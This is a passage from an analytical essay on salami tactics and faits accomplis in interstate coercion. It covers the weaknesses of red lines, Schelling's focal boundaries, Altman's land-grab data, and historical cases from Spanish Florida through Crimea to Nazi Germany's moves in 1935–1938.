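A threat can also have an exact trigger but an unclear response. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring "a full retaliatory response". Less than six months earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had set out a strategy of controlled and flexible response. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that the threat was probably inconsistent with that strategy, depending on what "full" meant to Kennedy or to the Russians. He still thought the threat had some force, because a full response was the sort of thing a government might do on impulse.

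### Four weaknesses of red lines

The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, described a crisis as a contest in which one state looks for things it can take without openly firing on the other, and its adversary sets red lines to stop it. He argued that a red line is especially vulnerable to a fait accompli if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

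Nothing distinguishes an arbitrary line from the alternatives on either side. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The figure was exact and inspectors could check it, but nothing special happens at 3.67. When Iran enriched to about 4.5 per cent in July 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement, the excess was too small to look like a rush to build a bomb.

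An imprecise commitment leaves its terms open to interpretation. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while Israel was negotiating to buy American fighter jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin agreed that, on his reading, an untested device that nobody had announced would not count. A promise not to "possess" such weapons would have been much clearer, but the Americans would have needed inspections to know whether Israel was keeping it.

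An incomplete line leaves open some routes to the challenger's goal. In 1948, the Western powers could hope to deter an attack on their troops in West Berlin, but the Soviet authorities instead closed the roads, railways and canals that supplied the city, which required no attack. The Western airlift then used a similar gap in the blockade, since the Soviets could have stopped it only by attacking the aircraft.

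A line is unverifiable if the challenger can cross it without the defender being able to prove it. In 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, while their government maintained that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. India fought to recover the heights anyway, so doubt about the facts does not always protect a challenger.

Of these weaknesses, better wording removes only imprecision. It can reduce incompleteness, but a defender can add clauses only for the routes it has thought of. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) describes working around an adversary's red lines as a common way for states to make gains in a crisis. A review of that article, *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* (South Asian Voices), distinguishes acting in a line's gray areas from going around the line altogether.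 For example, the lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) warned that China might seize islands in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea, while their garrisons were away because of severe weather. A promise to repel any attack on a garrison would not cover an empty island, and few drafters would think to mention storms. Adding every conceivable clause also has a drawback, because a longer list covers more trivial acts over which nobody expects a war.

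In the same slides, Altman called a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". His thesis supports this. In his data, two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, which could be an ambiguous border or an island between two states' core territories. A better map might settle an ambiguous border, but an island already has a clear shoreline, and the doubt is often about whether its owner would fight for it.

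### Boundaries that stand out

Some lines hold because both sides expect them to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people to coordinate with a partner without communicating. Asked to name the same side of a coin, 36 of 42 chose heads. Asked where and when they would meet somebody in New York, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Heads is no better than tails, but it comes to mind first, and each person expected the other to notice this too.

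Schelling thought enemies find limits in the same way. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had poison gas and did not use it on the battlefield. They could have settled on a rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Several of these rules might have made sense, but each raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Without negotiating, neither side could be confident that the other had the same version in mind, whereas "no gas" has only one version. If they had misunderstood each other at the first attempt, they might also have lost the chance of any limit at all.

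Geography can supply conspicuous lines. In the Korean War, water surrounded most of the battlefield and a river marked most of the northern frontier. Schelling thought the 38th parallel, which had divided the country before the war, became a powerful focus for a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". An army could advance to the waist without seeming determined to go further, or retreat to it without seeming likely to keep retreating. Someone who proposes to stop at an ordinary hill a few miles away has to justify the choice, and the opponent can propose another hill. The defender of a conspicuous line can at least ask, as Schelling put it, "If not here, where?", even though the line may not have much more to recommend it.

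A focal boundary also helps with crossings that are too slight to justify a response, because the defender can learn a lot about the challenger from a small step across it. In the earlier example, the defender who began 15 per cent sure that the challenger wanted everything never fought, because its suspicion grew too slowly. Suppose the first slice is no bigger than before but crosses a line that challengers with limited aims usually respect, so that an unlimited challenger is five times as likely to cross it. That step would raise the defender's belief to about 47 per cent, just above the level at which it would fight.

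This works only while challengers with limited aims respect the line. If patrols stray over a river every week, another patrol reveals very little about the other side's aims. A boundary also needs more than conspicuousness to hold. The water's edge is a conspicuous line, but it meant little once the parent had overlooked the child's wet feet. And no focal boundary stops an opponent who openly wants everything. North Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950, and American and South Korean forces crossed it in the other direction that autumn.

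### Fences against oneself

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) applied the idea to a person's own future choices. He imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. When he considers the next offer, he is already slightly less reluctant to murder than he was before the first.

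Suppose Gandhi is offered pills that each make him 1 per cent less pacifist, and he is comfortable losing 5 per cent but no more. He plans to take five and stop. After five, however, he is comfortable losing another 5 per cent, so he takes five more, and this continues until he is a murderer. Fearon's defender loses military strength with each concession, whereas Gandhi loses some of his desire to refuse the next pill. Quinn's self-torturer ends up worse off even though he dislikes pain as much as ever.

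Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a stopping point that a person picks in advance and defends without reconsidering it at each step. Gandhi might take five pills if he could bind himself to stop at 95 per cent. If he could not, he would do better to refuse the first pill, even though it would do little harm by itself. A limit of no pills is easier to defend than a limit of five, for the same reason that "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas". The simpler rule costs him five million dollars, and a person who always chooses the most defensible line will often give up things that were safe to have.

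The essay also considers fences that a group has to defend together. Suppose atheists hostile to religion make up 49 per cent of a country, and 51 small religions make up one per cent each. The government proposes to ban one sect, and the others, who never liked it, go along. After three bans, the remaining religions make up only 48 per cent and can no longer outvote the atheists. They would have been safer with a rule that nobody may ban any religion, which each of them could recognise and had a reason to defend from the start. This example is closer to Rákosi's salami than to the child at the waterside. Such a fence is hard to keep up because the first sect threatened may be one that the others dislike, and they have to defend it while they still feel safe themselves.

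## How does a challenger choose and take the steps?

A challenger seldom knows exactly what the defender would fight for, so it uses the result of each small step to choose the next. Schelling sketched the usual sequence in *The Art of Commitment*, and Maass added detail. The challenger makes a deniable probe, secures a gain, justifies it, promises to stop there, and pauses before the next probe. Challengers sometimes skip stages or change their order, but each stage makes it harder for the defender to justify a response.

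### From a probe to a secure gain

The challenger starts with a trespass that it can disown, such as a patrol that got lost or a raid by private citizens. The defender can avoid a confrontation by accepting the excuse. If it rejects the excuse, it may punish a genuine mistake and will look like the side that turned a small incident into a crisis. A probe can even be violent if it is small enough. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016), the security scholar Van Jackson describes North Korea's limited attacks on South Korea as recurring probes, calibrated to avoid retaliation by South Korea and the United States.

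If nobody objects to a step, such as a patrol, the challenger repeats it. Schelling compared the result to squatters' rights. By the tenth patrol, the defender has to explain why it is objecting now when it let the first nine pass, and it may seem to be the one departing from custom.

A patrol can still withdraw, so the challenger tries to leave behind something more permanent, such as a garrison, a fence or a new local administration. Once the defender has no realistic way to restore the old position, it can retaliate only to punish. It might hit the challenger elsewhere, but Maass points out that this could widen the conflict without recovering anything.

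The challenger also gives a lawful or defensive reason for what it has done. The reason doesn't have to persuade most people, because it mainly helps those in the defender's government who already want to avoid a fight. Ministers who would have agreed to resist an open conquest can then argue about whether a conquest has taken place. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination, a principle the Western democracies had championed.

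Next, the challenger says it wants nothing more, and might offer to sign a boundary treaty, for example. This is meant to calm the defender, which might fight over a small slice if it feared losing more later. The defender can then treat the loss as the last one, although the offer is less convincing each time the challenger repeats it.

Waiting between seizures makes the denial more believable. Maass warns that frequent or brazen seizures make a challenger look like an enemy worth defeating at great sacrifice, so a challenger that has secured one gain has reason to delay the next. If it can choose its moment, it will wait until the defender is in a recession, faces a threat elsewhere or is busy with disputes at home.

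Even from a failed probe, the challenger learns roughly where the defender's actual threshold for responding lies and whether the defender's allies will join in. If it can blame the attempt on somebody else, it may suffer few consequences. But the defender also learns where it is vulnerable, and the challenger can misread the reaction. Schelling suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that the attackers hoped would fall below the American threshold. They may then have misjudged the first American responses, which came before the United States sent ground troops.

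### Who has to start the fight?

In law, the party that had the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident can be held responsible for it. Schelling applied this idea to strategy. If neither side wants a clash, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the situation in its own favor and leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it.

Suppose a challenger wants an uninhabited island. While the defender's ships wait offshore, the challenger must decide whether to risk a battle by landing. Once its troops are on the beach, the defender must decide whether to risk one by removing them. Neither side is stronger or braver than before, but the defender can now keep the peace by doing nothing. Snyder and Diesing described this reversal of roles.

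Threats alone seldom persuade a challenger to give back what it has taken. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a Japanese study of coercion as a response to faits accomplis, Onishi found ten attempts in existing datasets, and one succeeded. Onishi argues that these challengers acted because they already doubted the other side's strength or willingness to use force. Such beliefs change slowly, so the challengers did not take later threats seriously. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the explanation fits the island example, because a challenger that expected the defender to fight would probably not have landed.

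A challenger can also apply pressure so slowly that the defender never has an obvious moment to resist. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force. They turn off the water and electricity and wait for the tenants to leave. A blockade works similarly. It does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the people inside can't easily say which day justifies opening fire. The puzzle about invading soldiers has the same structure. The blockaded side can also end the suffering by giving in, so the blockading power can blame the damage on its opponent's stubbornness.

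President Truman used slow pressure against an ally in June 1945. French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which they intended to annex as a "minor frontier adjustment". They announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. The other Allies would have had to attack French troops to expel them. Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, so they withdrew. They had committed themselves to resisting force, but that commitment did not cover a loss of supplies.

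### How big should a slice be?

A large step brings the challenger closer to its goal but gives the defender more reason to fight. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the whole Suez Canal in one step in 1956. Van Jackson thinks Nasser probably did not intend to trigger the Israeli invasion that followed.

Most challengers since 1945 have tried to take small areas. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, which draws on Altman's research, most of their seizures involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or mountains that they infiltrated covertly. A challenger can often take such places before anyone is there to resist, and the defender loses little of immediate use.

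Very small slices have their own drawback. They take longer to add up, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice a pattern. In the earlier numerical example, the defender that started out 15 per cent sure of the challenger's unlimited aims never fought over slices worth 10 out of 100. Suppose the challenger can choose a different size, while the other numbers stay the same and every slice is equally strong evidence:

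| Size of each slice | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Defender fights over the fourth slice, after losing 15 |
| 10 | Challenger takes everything in ten steps |
| 25 | Challenger takes everything in four steps |
| 45 | Defender fights over the first slice |

By the fourth slice, the defender is about 59 per cent sure that the challenger wants everything, whether the slices are worth 5 or 10. With slices of 5, the defender still has 85 to lose and expects to save about 31 by fighting. That is slightly more than the 30 it would lose from the fight itself, so it fights. With slices of 10, it has only 70 left and expects to save about 27, so it gives way. The challenger that takes smaller slices reveals its aims while the defender still has enough left to justify fighting.

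This result depends on how the defender learns. If its suspicion grew with the total amount taken, so that two slices of 5 raised it as much as one slice of 10, it would never fight over slices of 5 either. Real defenders probably notice both the number of incidents and their size.

Larger slices also leave less room for error. If retaliation harmed the defender by 20 instead of 30, the defender would fight over the first slice of 25, but would concede two slices of 10 before fighting over the third. A challenger that is unsure what the defender will tolerate therefore has reason to start small, but if it continues in small steps for too long, it may reveal its aims. Fearon's challenger doesn't face this problem, because it knows exactly how much it can take and the defender already knows its aims.

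### Florida, 1810–1819

In 1810, Spain still held Florida, which then extended far enough west to include Baton Rouge. Spain controlled the mouths of several rivers that Americans used to ship exports. Napoleon had put his brother Joseph on the Spanish throne, and Joseph's supporters were fighting a civil war against those of King Ferdinand VII. Spain's colonies farther south were beginning to rebel. American attempts to buy Florida had failed.

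According to *Salami Tactics*, President James Madison began with a probe that he could disown. He sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell people in West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. He also had the governor of Mississippi prepare militia in case of "internal convulsions". Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge in September 1810 and declared independence. A month later, Madison annexed the district and justified this as a defensive response to the breakdown of Spanish order, which his own agent had encouraged. To recover Baton Rouge, Spain would now have to challenge the United States rather than just defeat some local rebels.

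Madison's next probe went less well. In March 1812, another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island, just south of the Georgia border. Britain protested, and Madison disavowed Mathews. Yet he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots surrender any territory to Spain, and later said that if Spain refused them an amnesty, the refusal would justify delaying the territory's return. Spain eventually regained the island. Madison had learned that Britain would object, and he was able to retreat without admitting that he had ordered an advance.

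He made a smaller gain in 1813, while the United States was at war with Britain. Southern politicians wanted to seize all of Florida, but the Senate narrowly rejected the plan, and Congress authorised only the capture of Mobile. The Spanish there surrendered without a fight in April. The size of this slice depended on a disagreement between American regions, so it is not evidence that anyone had carefully calculated how much Spain would tolerate.

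The next major step came four years later. In the summer of 1817, adventurers led by Gregor MacGregor, a Scot, took Amelia Island and proclaimed a republic. After they abandoned it, the French corsair Louis-Michel Aury occupied the island in the name of independent Mexico. Madison's successor, James Monroe, sent troops to expel Aury's men that December and cited the disorder as evidence that Spain could no longer govern. The disorder, which the United States had not needed to create, let it present another advance as law enforcement.

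In March 1818, General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men and orders to eliminate the threat from the Seminole people. He also seized the Spanish forts at St Marks and Pensacola, which left Spain with St Augustine. Jackson ordered his men to capture that too, but President James Monroe countermanded him. Monroe said that Jackson had exceeded his orders, and rebuked him so strongly that Spain's negotiator, Luis de Onís, believed him. But the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, defended the seizures as self-defence and used them in the negotiations. He warned Onís that if they did not settle soon, Spain would have none of Florida left to cede.

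Spain thought a war would put the rest of its empire in too much danger. In October 1818, the major European powers agreed not to give it military aid, and in December Adams threatened to recognise the rebel republics in Latin America. Under the treaty of 1819, Spain ceded Florida, and the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain. The treaty also fixed a boundary from the Gulf of Mexico to the Pacific. By agreeing to it, the United States promised to stop there and gave up any claim to Texas. Six years later, Adams told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the boundary.

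The United States followed the method closely in Florida, but its denials explain only part of its success. Spanish leaders called American conduct "Machiavellian" but gave way because they lacked the troops and allies to hold the territory. Adams also secured the last step by bargaining with threats, which he could do because the earlier seizures had left Spain with so little to defend.

### Georgia and Crimea, 2008–2014

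Russia had built up its influence in the separatist Georgian region of South Ossetia long before the 2008 war. It subsidised the region's budget, controlled much of its security apparatus and gave its inhabitants Russian passports. The passports meant that Moscow could later justify an intervention as the defence of its own citizens.

In August 2008, separatist attacks provoked Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, into launching an assault on South Ossetia. Russia could then describe its invasion as retaliation. In a five-day war, its troops detached South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another separatist region, from Georgia. Russia recognised both as independent states, which made the old position much harder to restore. The occupying troops also took smaller pieces of land by moving border fences farther into Georgia at night.

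The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else in response. Its defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that America had spent 45 years trying to avoid a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change course. The war therefore gave Moscow useful evidence about how far it could go before the United States would respond forcefully.

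Nearly six years later, Russia moved faster in Crimea. In February 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms put up checkpoints between the peninsula and the rest of Ukraine, then seized the parliament, airports and military bases. The interim government in Kyiv told its personnel not to resist. It had no American military support, and it feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia a pretext for a larger invasion. Once Russia held the peninsula, Ukraine would have had to attack to get it back. The U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

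Putin said that he was protecting Russians in Crimea and offered a referendum as proof of consent. Officials reported 97 per cent support on a turnout of 83 per cent, but the ballot had no option to keep the existing arrangement. Figures that his own Human Rights Council released by mistake suggested 50 to 60 per cent support on a turnout of 30 per cent. He at first denied that Russian troops had taken part, and dropped the denial only after the annexation. When armed men seized government buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, he again said that they were local residents, although captured soldiers admitted to being Russian paratroopers.

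Putin probably expected sanctions this time, because Crimea was an open annexation and, after Georgia, made a pattern easier to see. The G8 group of leading economies suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages. Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put the sanctions' total damage at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Putin may have expected less harm, since oil stayed near $100 a barrel until August 2014 and the later fall in its price added to Russia's losses. He tried to limit the punishment by banning European farm produce and suggesting that energy supplies might be interrupted.

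In return, Russia secured its naval base at Sevastopol and, with the war in the east, halted Ukraine's progress towards joining NATO. Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80 per cent. The sanctions were expensive, but they did not make him give up Crimea.

### Did the challengers plan it?

Maass chose the two cases because they closely fit his model, and he left cases in which states did not use salami tactics for later research. The cases show that challengers in very different periods have used similar methods. To show that the conditions in his model usually lead states to use these tactics, researchers would also need to study expansionist states that faced a weak rival and an easy target but did nothing.

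The evidence of planning is stronger for Florida than for Georgia or Crimea. Madison instructed Wykoff and Mathews to start in West Florida and then move into East Florida. Much less is known about what Putin discussed with his inner circle. The passports in Georgia suggest preparation, but a government can create an excuse for intervention before it has decided to intervene. In Crimea, Putin seems to have reacted to the unexpected fall of Yanukovych.

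Maass reasonably allows for opportunism, since Monroe did not plan MacGregor's arrival on Amelia Island. But this makes the account hard to disprove, because almost any later seizure can count as evidence of wider ambitions.

If the benefits Maass lists for Crimea (the naval base, the setback to NATO and the domestic support) together outweighed the expected sanctions, Putin had reason to annex the peninsula even if he wanted nothing else. The annexation would then be an isolated land grab by Maass's definition. Russia's role in the war in eastern Ukraine later in 2014 is evidence against this reading. The full-scale invasion in February 2022 shows that Putin's aims were much wider by then, but not that he already had them when he took Crimea.

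## How often do small seizures succeed?

Maass chose Florida and Crimea because they fitted his model, so they cannot show how often small seizures succeed. Measuring that requires counting seizures, including failed attempts. Altman has done this for territory, compiling a list of states' attempts to take land from one another since 1918 and extending it several times.

### What counts as a land grab

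In his 2018 slides, Altman imagined a robber with a gun who meets a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

A researcher cannot see whether a government intended brute force, coercion or a fait accompli, so Altman sorted cases by what the government tried to take and how. Attempts to conquer an entire state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, represent brute force. Coerced cessions, in which a state hands over territory because another has publicly threatened it, represent coercion. Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia this way in 1938. Land grabs, which are attempts to conquer a small part of a state, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea,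 represent the fait accompli.

These rules are practical, but they use the size of the target to determine the method. Seizing a border town counts as a land grab even if the state fully expects a war over it. If a state tries to take over its whole neighbour in a few days, hoping that nobody will resist, that counts as brute force, although the state is making a similar bet to the man who grabs the wallet.

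Altman's category is also wider than salami tactics. Unlike Maass's definition, it does not require a lasting rivalry or any prospect of repetition, so the list mixes salami tactics with seizures by states that wanted only one piece of land.

### Grabbing and threatening

Between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory in 112 land grabs and obtained it through public threats only 13 times, according to Altman's article *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017). The Belfer Center's *Land Grabs and the Evolution of Territorial Conquest*, a summary of his seminar on the data, lists 105 land grabs since 1918, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

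The way Altman counted counterattacks matters more. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), a report on the article in the magazine The National Interest, pointed out that only 84 of the 112 land grabs were separate episodes. The other 28 were immediate attempts by the victim to take the land back, which Altman counted as land grabs in their own right. Without those 28, land grabs still outnumber coerced cessions by more than six to one.

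The magazine also gave the figures since 1945, and subtraction gives the earlier ones:

| Period | Land grabs | Cessions to public threats | Land grabs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 | 1.1 |

The annual rate of faits accomplis barely changed, although The National Interest concluded that they were on the rise. The world also has about three times as many states as it had in 1918, so the average state now grabs land less often. Coerced cessions fell from about four a decade to two in 72 years.

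The count of 112 gains by land grab against 13 by public threat doesn't show that grabbing works better than threatening, because a success rate also needs the failures. If states had made 20 public threats and won land with 13 of them, threats would have worked 65 per cent of the time, and land grabs might have done worse. The comparison shows how states have acquired territory, but not which method they would be wise to choose.

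It also leaves out private threats, and threats that nobody needed to voice because the weaker side could see what was coming. Threats and seizures can work together, as they did for the United States in Florida. Altman noted in his slides that a challenger does not need credibility to seize something, but that credibility helps it keep what it has seized.

### How often the defender fights

To succeed, a state must keep the land it seizes. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 but had lost them by the middle of June. A count of seizures therefore mixes gains that lasted decades with gains that lasted weeks.

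In 28 of the 84 separate episodes, or a third, the victim counterattacked at once to recover the land. In the other two-thirds, the challenger got through the first and probably most dangerous stage. That two-thirds is not a full success rate, because a victim might attack later or a challenger might withdraw for some other reason. A counterattack also does not always become a war. Altman wrote that "most land grabs do not start wars" and that fewer still lead to long and intense ones.

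Islands have been safer targets. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018, 28 of them separate episodes, and only the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim. One war in 28 is just under 4 per cent, but with so few cases the real risk could be far below 1 per cent or as high as 18 per cent. The Falklands were also unusual among the seized islands because they had a settled population who wanted to remain British and a small garrison of marines.

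Many of the disputed islands are in geographical gray areas, as were two-thirds of all the land grabs in Altman's 2015 thesis. He found that challengers in gray areas were more likely to make a gain without provoking a war, and argued that states chose such places so often for this reason. In the Belfer Center seminar, he said that seizures of core territory often provoked wars and became less common in the 1980s, while seizures in gray areas have continued and seldom lead to war.

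It is less clear that the ambiguity itself keeps the peace. Islands between two countries are usually remote and often uninhabited, so an owner might decline to fight for one even if every map agreed on who owned it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare places with similar value and defences, some with a clear owner and some without. The 84 episodes, spread over a century, may not include enough close matches.

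### Smaller targets after 1945

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman argued that attempts to take whole states had almost disappeared, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Many scholars had thought that a norm of territorial integrity, the rule that states must not take each other's land by force, made conquest much rarer after 1945 and had nearly ended it by 1975.

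Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area first and tried to avoid war. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the defender is less likely to fight.

Altman used this pattern as evidence against the view that a norm against conquest changed how states behave. If states had come to accept that taking land was wrong, they should have given up small seizures as well as large ones, but seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places did not decline. He concluded that states are mainly constrained from aggression that is likely to cause a war, and that the change in conquest resulted from the decline of war rather than causing it.

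The pattern Altman found is good evidence against a norm that restrains all states equally, but weaker evidence against a norm that other states enforce only when a seizure is large enough. Such a norm would have the same weakness as a red line. It would forbid any seizure, but other states would act only against large ones, so challengers would adapt by taking less at a time. This would produce the pattern Altman found even if the norm were still preventing large conquests.

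Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the period to 2024 and covers 175 attempts at conquest. Conquest attempts are a broader category than the 112 land grabs in the 2017 article, so the higher total does not mean that states made 63 more land grabs in the eight added years. *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice about the book from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he was once a fellow, reports his finding that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

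Land grabs rarely lead to war, but if governments seldom start wars of conquest on purpose, the few land grabs that go wrong can account for many of the wars that remain. These failures can also be very dangerous. In his 2018 slides, Altman counted two occasions on which nuclear powers had fought each other, both over small pieces of land: China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. He thought a miscalculated fait accompli was probably the most likely route to a war with Russia or China.

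### Officers and embattled governments

In Maass's model, a state weighs the value of a slice against what the defender might do. But many of the places that states have seized are worth very little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argued that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnicity of its residents explains most attempts at conquest since 1945. They thought people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that military officers take small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have a lot of political power.

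An officer can gain from a seizure that harms his country. Suppose a hilltop is worth 2 to the state, and taking it carries a one-in-five chance of a punishment that would do 20 in harm. The state's expected loss is 4, twice the hilltop's value, so a careful government would leave it alone. An officer who suffers a tenth of any punishment expects to lose only 0.4, so he has good reason to attack if success would bring him a promotion he values at 2.

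This weakens the picture of a challenger that works out how much the defender will tolerate and sizes each slice accordingly. If ambitious officers grab hilltops whatever their government wants, a seizure is also weaker evidence of that government's aims. In the earlier numerical example, each slice doubled the odds that the challenger wanted everything, and a defender that started at 15 per cent was 85 per cent sure by the sixth slice. If each slice multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the defender is 31 per cent sure by the sixth. When a challenger disowns a probe by blaming an overzealous officer, it will sometimes be telling the truth.

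Even a government that did not order a seizure may keep the land, because returning it would be humiliating or would anger the army. The defender's losses then add up as if the government had planned the seizures. But threatening the government will be less effective if the person who decides to advance expects someone else to suffer the punishment.

Governments can also seize land for domestic reasons. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, models a regime that fears being overthrown. If the regime and its opposition both value a piece of land, the regime may seize it to satisfy the opposition. If only the opposition values it, the regime takes a smaller piece, if that is not too expensive. When the danger of overthrow is high and the two sides are badly informed about each other, the regime makes seizures that are more likely to escalate.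 The thesis also reports statistical evidence that domestic turbulence leads to land grabs, and its case studies include the Falklands, which Argentina's unpopular military government invaded.

Such a regime still calculates, but much of the gain it seeks is domestic. In Maass's terms, the slice brings a benefit unrelated to influence over the rival. A defender that looks only at the land's value will underestimate the chance of an attack, and may also be wrong to expect another one after the domestic crisis has passed.

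### One seizure and a series

Salami tactics need repeated success, and a risk that looks small for one step can become large over several. If each island grab carried a 1-in-28 chance of war, a challenger that made ten would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one war. If each land grab carried a one-in-three chance of an immediate counterattack, only about 13 per cent of challengers would make five grabs without provoking a counterattack.

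These calculations assume that the risk stays the same at each step, but in the models it can rise as the defender grows suspicious or fall as the defender runs out of things to defend. To find out which is more common, a researcher would need to group the seizures by challenger and defender and check whether resistance grew or faded within each group. A researcher can't learn this from the total alone, whether it is 112 or 175, and there may be few real series if many of the seizures were isolated.

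Successful deterrence is a harder problem because it leaves no seizures to count. Suppose challengers want to take 100 places. They seize the 30 they think are weakly defended and end up in three wars. The other 70 have strong garrisons or reliable allies, and trying to take them would have caused 35 wars. A historian would record 30 seizures and a war rate of 10 per cent, but the rate would have been 38 per cent if the challengers had tried to take all 100.

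Altman finds that challengers now prefer places without garrisons. This may be because garrisons deter them, or because governments do not bother to station troops on land they care little about. Either way, the low rate of war applies to the targets that challengers chose, and it would be a serious mistake for a challenger to treat it as the risk of seizing any small territory.

Counts of land grabs also miss steps that fall short of taking land, such as a new patrol, a fishing ban or a law that declares a reef to be part of a province. Andrew Chubb, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, tried to record these in *PRC Assertiveness in the South China Sea* (2021). He catalogued China's assertive moves in the dispute year by year from 1970 to 2015 and sorted them into four types. Declarative moves are claims made in words, such as laws and official statements. Demonstrative moves, such as patrols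 and surveys, put a claim into practice without directly confronting a rival. Coercive moves threaten or punish a rival. The fourth type is the use of force.

Chubb found new assertive moves in most of these years, so China did not suddenly abandon a passive policy. But he dated the most important acceleration to 2007, when China began to patrol and interfere with its rivals' activities much more regularly. That was before the 2008 financial crisis and five years before Xi Jinping came to power, the two events that many accounts of Chinese assertiveness start from.

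A steady accumulation of moves over 45 years looks more like salami tactics than any single land grab does, but it does not prove that China was testing how much its rivals would tolerate. China acquired many more ships over the period and may have patrolled more often simply because it could. Its rivals were also occupying reefs and looking for oil, and a record of China's moves alone cannot show which were responses to theirs.

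## What happened in four well-documented campaigns?

Unlike a count of land grabs, the history of a whole series can show how a defender's reasoning changed as its losses mounted. Writers on salami tactics often point to Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union just after the Second World War, according to Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013). Germany's opponents gave way for four years and then went to war, while the Soviet record is more mixed.

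### Germany, 1935–1939

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned conscription and an air force, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region along the French and Belgian borders. It also forbade union with Austria unless the League of Nations agreed. At Locarno in 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western border and the demilitarised Rhineland, but they had to help at once only if a breach was "flagrant" and required immediate action. France had an alliance with Czechoslovakia, while Britain had no alliances in eastern Europe.

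In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Germany had been rearming in secret for years, so the announcement mainly tested whether anyone would object to open rearmament. Britain, France and Italy condemned it in April. Two months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of the Royal Navy. British ministers reasoned that Germany would rearm anyway, and that an agreed limit was better than none.

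On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, and about 3,000 of them continued towards the French frontier. Hitler said that France's new pact with the Soviet Union had already broken the Locarno treaty. In the same speech he offered non-aggression pacts and denied having any territorial claims in Europe. France's generals told their government, which faced an election within weeks, that they could not expel the troops without a general mobilisation. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only going into their own back garden. Three weeks earlier, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had suggested bargaining the zone away while Britain could still get something for it.

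Hitler's interpreter later recalled him saying that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched into the Rhineland, though nobody can be sure he would have. The step mattered for later ones because Germany then fortified the border, which made it harder for France to help its eastern allies by attacking from the west.

Germany took Austria next. On 11 March 1938 it forced the Austrian chancellor to resign, two days before a planned referendum on independence, and German troops marched in the following morning. Italy had sent troops to the Austrian border in 1934 to warn Hitler off, but by 1938 Mussolini was his partner. France had no government that weekend. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that only force could have prevented the annexation.

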